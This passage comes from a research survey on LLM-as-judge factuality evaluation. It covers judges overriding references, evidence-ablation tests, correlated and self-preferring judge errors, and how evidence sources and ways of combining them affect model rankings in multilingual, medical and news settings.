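Supplying a reference doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on four question sets by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For each question, they prepared one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The judge was supposed to accept whichever answer matched the reference it received, even if that reference was wrong.

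A random swap replaced the reference with an unrelated answer of the same type. For a question about the best goalkeeper, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer from GPT-5, which for the same question was the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Random swap: before | After | Plausible swap: before | After |
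|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50 percent. The most common error was rejecting an answer that agreed with the false reference. When the researchers chose a false reference that matched what the judge had learned, the drop in score almost disappeared. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, but they favored what they had learned when the reference contradicted it.

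Not all capable judges fail this way, and training a model to reason seems to help. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, where the ordinary version lost 49.3. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem and call it a fundamental limitation of current judges, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, that making a model larger doesn't reliably help. Within the Qwen family, some larger models were more affected than smaller ones.

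Asking an ordinary model to reason is less reliable. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's loss on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points for random swaps but shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 for plausible ones. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the random-swap loss to 34.1 points.

Real references are rarely as absurd as the random swaps, and a judge that overrules a reference is sometimes right. A grading rubric in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) permits a "World Knowledge Override" in rare cases. With ordinary references, the effect may be small. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that its Gemini 2.5 Pro grader occasionally used outside knowledge but agreed with a GPT-5 grader on 98.2 percent of 4,160 responses.

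### Taking the evidence away

A verdict can agree with the evidence without depending on it. To separate the two, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, delete the evidence that a judge cites and ask again. The method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, works as follows:

1. The judge reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences, gives a verdict, and cites the sentences it relied on.
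2. The program deletes those sentences and repeats the question.
3. After four rounds of deletion, the researchers compare the judge's accuracy with its original accuracy.

All the claims have a correct label of "supported" or "refuted". Once the evidence is removed, a judge that depends on it should answer "not enough information", and its measured accuracy should fall to zero. In one example, without the sentence saying that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, a judge may keep its verdict on that claim and cite an unrelated sentence.

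| Judge, on FEVER | Original accuracy | Share of accuracy kept after one deletion | Share kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf judges rely more on their own knowledge than on the evidence, but the figures don't support this for every judge. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle each claim, not every relevant sentence, so a judge may keep its verdict after one sentence is deleted because another still supports it. That would explain why Gemini's accuracy fell almost to zero when more sentences were deleted.

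Verdicts that stay the same after four deletions are stronger evidence that the model is relying on memory. GPT-4o mini kept 22 percent of its accuracy on FEVER's Wikipedia claims, but only 1 percent on claims from scientific papers, which it is less likely to have memorised.

Fine-tuning on claims and evidence made the judge worse at withholding a verdict when evidence was missing. A Llama 3.1 8B judge trained this way reached 96.2 percent accuracy on FEVER and kept 89 percent of that after four deletions. Its training examples always contained the evidence, so it never had to learn when to withhold a verdict. After training that included examples with the evidence removed, the judge was nearly as accurate, at 95.7 percent, but kept less than 1 percent of that accuracy after a single deletion.

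Judges can also disregard evidence they found themselves. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. When they gave a one-sided verdict on a claim with conflicting evidence, their own list usually included evidence against that verdict.

A metric that retrieves evidence may therefore still be using the judge's knowledge for some of its verdicts, which makes evidence sources look more alike than they are. Suppose the judge decides a share m of claims from memory whatever it reads. Then

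measured a − b = m × (a − b from memory) + (1 − m) × (a − b from the source)

The memory term is the same for every source, so the difference between two sources is multiplied by 1 − m. If one source has an a − b of 0.65, another has 0.45, and m is 0.3, the difference falls from 0.20 to 0.14. Researchers can't determine m from UFO's published results, but they could estimate it for any metric by rerunning the judge without evidence and checking which verdicts stay the same.

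### How shared mistakes distort a ranking

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often make the same mistakes, so a judge's false beliefs often match those of the model it is checking. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided.

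Kim and colleagues then tested the simplest form of judging from memory, using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose, for example, that a judge answers 80 percent of questions correctly, model A 90 percent and model B 70 percent, and that each of the three gets right every question a weaker one does. The judge can't reward A for the 10 percent of questions that only A gets right. It also accepts any wrong answer that matches its own, and B gives more of those than A.

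| How often a shared failure gives the same wrong answer | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Never | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% for both models | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| 60% for A, 97% for B | 86% | 89.4% | −3.4 points |

The judge's lack of knowledge removes half of the gap, and mistakes shared with the judge remove most of the rest. The ranking reverses in the last row, which uses the 97 percent agreement that Kim and colleagues measured between two closely related Llama models. Such close pairs are unusual, and sharing a developer raised agreement by only about two points on average. In the example, B overtakes A only if it repeats the judge's mistakes more than 80 percent of the time.

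### Preference for the judge's own family

Self-preference can extend to related models and to disputes that aren't about facts. Researchers usually measure it by comparing a judge's rating of its own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a difference in scores isn't enough to show self-preference, because a model may rate its own family highly when that family's answers really are better.

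*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared eight judges on medical answers and found self-preference in all of them. The two GPT judges, Terra and Sol, showed the most. Terra's answers ranked second overall, but Terra placed its own answer above 93.7 percent of competitors. Opus wrote the best answers by the judges' combined ratings but had only the fourth-largest self-preference, so answer quality doesn't explain the pattern.

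The result also depends on the measure. Terra gave its own answers lower raw scores than other judges did, which alone would suggest that it was biased against itself, but it still ranked them above most competitors' answers.

Self-bias can be large enough to change which of two closely scored models ranks higher. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by only 0.02, about as much as the measured self-bias. Not every judge favours its own answers. Llama 3 8B underrated its own in that study, and *UDA* (2025) found self-preference ranging from −38 to +90 percent on Arena-Hard, a set of general user requests. Both papers measure preferences about general answer quality, so their figures don't show how often a judge accepts false claims from its own model family.

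Using a panel of judges from several companies can dilute each model's self-preference, but it does less to correct mistakes that the whole panel shares. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judge built to apply scoring rules. The language models' errors were correlated, even when the researchers used each company's more capable models.

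## Which sources suit which tasks, and does combining them help?

No evidence source has done best on every task. Web search supported more claims than Wikipedia in the biographies Amatya and colleagues used, while Wikipedia supported more in *LLMpedia*'s test of heavily edited topics. The right source depends on the subject, language and date of the facts the evaluated models write about. Most studies that vary the source measure only whether verdicts on single claims are correct, but more accurate verdicts don't always widen the gap between two models' scores.

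### Rare subjects and languages other than English

Checking claims about a little-known person requires a source with detailed text about them, and Wikipedia may have only a short article or none. *Multi-FAct* (2024) checked English biographies of 100 people against the English Wikipedia and against Wikipedia in a language of the person's region. The longer the regional article, the closer the score based on it was to the score based on the English Wikipedia. Pooling several non-English Wikipedias worked better than using one, but pooling can't help when the only article is short.

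*An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) compared more kinds of evidence. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, both now obsolete, wrote biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. The comparison used biographies of 32 people per language, including local and international figures, both popular and obscure. Native speakers labelled the claims using one Wikipedia page, then the whole internet, and the second set of labels served as the standard. Gemini Pro was also the automatic judge.

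The study reports accuracy on claims but did not test how well the metrics tell models apart. It does give a score for each model under each source, so the gap between the two models can be calculated. The table shows GPT-4's lead in points, along with accuracy averaged over the two models' claims.

| Judge and evidence | Spanish: accuracy | Lead | Arabic: accuracy | Lead | Bengali: accuracy | Lead |
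|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, one Wikipedia page | 74% | 9.5 | 78% | 17.3 | 58% | 9.2 |
| Gemini Pro, Google search | 87% | 8.8 | 83% | 15.4 | 87% | 12.4 |
| Gemini Pro, Wikipedia page and text from GPT-4's memory | 88% | 14.7 | 84% | 18.0 | 73% | 10.6 |
| People, one Wikipedia page | 91% | 13.1 | 90% | 21.0 | 68% | 3.4 |
| People, whole internet | Standard | 14.4 | Standard | 21.3 | Standard | 15.5 |

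Google search made the judge more accurate in all three languages, but GPT-4's measured lead grew only in Bengali and shrank slightly in Spanish and Arabic. Most of the claims were true, so accuracy mainly reflects how many true claims the judge accepts. With Google, the judge also accepted far more false claims. In Spanish, the share of false claims it accepted (b) rose from 0.19 to 0.47, and a − b fell from 0.54 to 0.43. In Bengali, the Wikipedia pages were missing so much information that the gain in accepted true claims outweighed the extra false ones, and a − b rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

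With biographies of 32 people, changes of a point or two in the lead mean little. The change for human checkers in Bengali is much larger. The lead they found using one Wikipedia page was about four fifths smaller than the lead they found using the whole internet. But this result depends on who the biographies are about. On a separate set of 100 people, native speakers using a single Bengali Wikipedia page found a lead of 13.2 points.

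Adding text that GPT-4 generated from memory gave the widest lead in Spanish and Arabic, but it meant that GPT-4 supplied evidence for its own biographies. In Spanish, the judge accepted 79 percent of GPT-4's false claims and 33 percent of Gemini Pro's. GPT-4 made few false claims, so this hardly changed its score. A less accurate model's score could rise much more if it supplied its own evidence.

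The best Wikipedia edition also depended on the person. The Spanish and Arabic editions were better for people popular in the region, and the English edition was better for obscure international figures. The Bengali edition did worse than the English one for every group, including local people.

### Medicine

Medical evidence has to match the patient as well as the topic. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours. A passage that gives the dose per kilogram of body weight is about the same drug but doesn't directly settle the claim.

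Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2026), in *MedScore*, checked one set of medical answers against several sources. They took 300 doctors' replies from an online forum and had a language model expand them into longer chatbot answers. Using the same judge, Mistral Small 3, and the same claims, they got three very different scores:

- 78.1 percent from the judge's own knowledge
- 70.1 percent from a collection of medical papers and textbooks
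- 94.7 percent from the doctor's original reply

The last score is high because the answers were expansions of the doctor's replies, so it measures how faithful the answers are to those replies. The lowest score is partly due to missing evidence, which the researchers name as the main reason the judge rejected true claims. They had removed Wikipedia from the collection because searches sometimes returned the plots of medical dramas.

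*MedScore* shows how far the choice of source can move a score, but it doesn't report whether the scores separate models or agree with human verdicts on these claims. The method of extracting claims mattered about as much as the source. With FActScore's extraction, the score from the medical collection fell from 70.1 to 50.0 percent, largely because FActScore produced many fragments that nobody could verify.

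The follow-up by Huang, Dai and colleagues did compare the judge's verdicts with clinicians' verdicts, on answers about mental health and pregnancy. The judge could label a claim supported, refuted, ambiguous (when passages conflict) or without evidence. GPT-5.4, using the best of four search methods, labeled only 26 percent of the errors clinicians marked as "refuted". Counting every label except "supported" as an error raised this to 56 percent, and the judge labeled the other 44 percent as "supported".

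Changing only the search method, while keeping the same 30.3 million passages, raised the share of supported claims from 65.0 to 78.3 percent. The researchers also tried broader sources, including Google results from authoritative sites and Google Scholar, but these did not solve the problem of missed errors. They concluded that the weakness is in the whole approach of retrieving passages and then judging. They did not rank the models that wrote the answers, but a judge that misses this many errors would shrink the gaps between them.

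### Recent events

For news, the source must include text published after the event, and preferably after any corrections. A fixed collection goes out of date and may leave out the kinds of pages that cover news. Huang, Dai and colleagues tested a judge that searched a medical collection. It refuted 81 percent of the false claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, but only 34 percent of those in CovidFact, whose evidence came from Google results. The collection held about 90 percent of SciFact's evidence, but much of CovidFact's came from news articles and other web pages outside it. The claims also differ, so missing evidence may not explain the whole difference.

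Vazhentsev and colleagues' test is a more direct comparison because it kept the claims fixed. In that test, search clearly helped one small judge on AVeriTeC's real-world claims. Neither study ranked models, but UFO did, and the news articles supplied with the task made it worse at telling models apart, so an article about an event can't replace a search.

### Answers with citations

When an answer cites its sources, the judge needs the cited passages to check the citations. It also needs independent evidence to check the facts, because a model that accurately cites a poor page will pass the citation check.

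The solar-cell study comes closest to testing the difference. Its stronger judge ranked every system correctly when it was given the right answers, but ranked one pair incorrectly when it had only the material each system had retrieved.

Giving every model the same documents keeps differences in search skill from affecting the ranking. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) does this in a test of answers about heart-disease guidelines. One model retrieves the relevant sections, and every evaluated model receives those sections and must quote the exact wording behind each claim. A program can check that a quotation is exact, but a judge still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

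*MedProbeBench* (2026) checks each claim in model-written medical guidelines against its citations, and also compares the claims and references with those in an expert guideline. Comparing with the expert guideline can show what a model left out, which checking citations alone cannot do.

### Three ways to combine sources

A metric with several sources can try them in order, pool their passages, or use one chosen for the task. These approaches lead to different verdicts when the sources disagree.

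Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, give the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from international football because of President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported this, but the BBC reported that Pogba called the story "total fake" and planned legal action. A search might return five passages, three repeating the rumour and two carrying the denial.

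| Rule | What happens | Verdict on the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| In order, Mehr first | The judge finds an answer and stops | Accepted |
| In order, BBC first | The judge finds the denial and stops | Rejected |
| Pool, majority vote | Three passages outvote two | Accepted |
| Pool, any contradiction counts against the claim | The denial is enough | Rejected |
| Choose by task | For sports news, the metric uses only outlets with a good record, such as the BBC | Rejected |

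Rejecting every disputed claim works here, but it would also reject the true claim that Pogba had not retired, because Mehr's report contradicts it.

**Trying sources in order** saves time and suits cases where one source is clearly better. UFO moves on when it finds no answer. FIRE, a method described in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026), has the judge decide whether it has enough evidence or needs another search. If the first source settles a share c of both true and false claims, then

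a − b = c × (a − b for the first source) + (1 − c) × (a − b for the second)

With c = 0.6 and values of 0.90 and 0.65, the result is 0.80. If the first source's value is 0.40 instead, the result is 0.50 and the metric would do better with the second source alone, so a poor source does the most harm when the metric consults it first.

**Pooling** can be better than either source alone, provided that each covers claims the other lacks. If the judge accepts a claim when either source supports it, and the sources' errors are independent, then

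a = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

b = 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)

Combining two sources that each have a = 0.70 and b = 0.10 gives a = 0.91 and b = 0.19, so a − b rises from 0.60 to 0.72. But adding the narrow source from the earlier example (a = 0.50, b = 0.05) to the broad one (a = 0.95, b = 0.30) gives a = 0.975 and b = 0.335, so a − b falls from 0.65 to 0.64. The broad source already covers nearly every true claim, so the narrow one mostly adds mistakes. Real sources also copy from one another, which makes a second source less useful than in these calculations.

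**Choosing the source by task** fits UFO's results, since supplied documents helped on MS MARCO but hurt on HotpotQA. *LLMpedia* applies a similar rule to the web with its list of vetted websites. Researchers have to choose the source for each task before scoring and use it for every model. Otherwise, they could pick whichever source favours the model they prefer.

### Conflicting evidence and source credibility

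Ge and colleagues built the CONFACT dataset to test how judges handle such conflicts. They searched Google for 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated and kept those that some results supported and others contradicted. People confirmed the conflict for 287 claims, 51 of them true and 236 false.

The researchers then tried several ways of using the passages. Some used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 on the 287 claims. Both a and b were calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

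| Method | Accuracy | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each passage separately, then take a majority vote | 82.9% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Read all passages together | 70.0% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Remove outlets with poor ratings first | 69.3% | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Rank passages by relevance and credibility | 67.2% | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Read all passages with a description of each outlet | 72.8% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

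Majority voting has the best accuracy but is nearly useless for comparing models. It accepted 2 of the 51 true claims and rejected everything else. Because most claims are false, rejecting every claim would be right 82 percent of the time. A metric using this rule would shrink a true ten-point gap between two models to 0.4 points.

Describing each outlet to the judge worked best here, and Ge and colleagues also favour giving this information at the final stage. They suggest that filtering and ranking lose information, because a credible outlet may not have the most relevant passage and a single score leaves out much of what the description contains. However, the improvement was only eight more correct answers out of 287, and Qwen-2, one of the other two judges, gained only two. Doubling the number of passages to ten did not help Llama 3.1.

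Good reliability ratings for outlets are also hard to get. The people who labelled the dataset trusted about 70 percent of the misleading outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. Descriptions that a language model wrote for unrated outlets did not clearly help. CONFACT measures verdicts on claims that people made, and nobody used it to rank language models.

### Training a judge on several sources

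Another option is to train the judge to read many kinds of evidence. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained FENCE, a judge based on Llama 3 8B, this way. They started with public collections of claims that people had checked against documents, then added written explanations of the verdicts and extra documents from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.

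The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of a and 1 − b, over ten test collections. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives a − b.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 66.4% | 0.33 |
| Public collections | 71.8% | 0.44 |
| With explanations | 73.7% | 0.47 |
| With explanations and extra documents | 74.7% | 0.49 |

The extra documents raised the score by one point on average. They helped on eight of the ten collections, by up to 4.3 points, and lowered the score by 2.3 points on one set of news summaries. All ten tests supplied the document, so the result shows only that varied training makes a metric slightly better at using a document it is given. The study did not test whether searching several sources improves verdicts or helps tell language models apart.

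FENCE's training data also included few sources that disagreed with each other. Xie and colleagues kept a new document only if another model, reading it, reached the same verdict that people had reached using the original document. This filter kept the training labels accurate, with 44 of 45 sampled documents passing a manual check, but it removed documents that supported a different verdict. A judge trained this way may still have difficulty with the Pogba claim.

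### Sources by task

The preferences below are judgements from the studies so far. "Single study" marks an entry whose main support comes from one comparison.

| Task | Preferred source | Strength of the evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Reference answers that people have checked | Strong for verdicts, with several studies; fewer compare rankings | Wrong or outdated references |
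| Questions that invite misconceptions | Human-written answers | Single study (UFO), which did measure separation | The models and judge are obsolete |
| Summaries and questions about a document | The supplied document | Good for faithfulness, with several benchmarks | True additions count as errors |
| Well-known subjects in English | Full Wikipedia articles | Single study (*LLMpedia*), with only two systems | Missing recent or minor details |
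| Rare subjects | Web search, with a separate test of relevance | Moderate; two studies favour the web for verdicts | Credit for facts about something else |
| Languages other than English | Web search where the local Wikipedia is thin | Single study (Vu and colleagues), with two models | The judge accepts more false claims |
| Medicine | Answers checked by clinicians, or else a medical collection | Weak; neither study of medical answers ranked models | Missed errors and evidence about the wrong patients |
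| Recent events | Web search, with descriptions of the outlets | Moderate for search; single study for descriptions (Ge and colleagues) | Rumours that outnumber corrections |
| Answers with citations | Cited passages for the citations, and a shared reference for the facts | Single study (solar cells) compared the two | Models that supply their own evidence |
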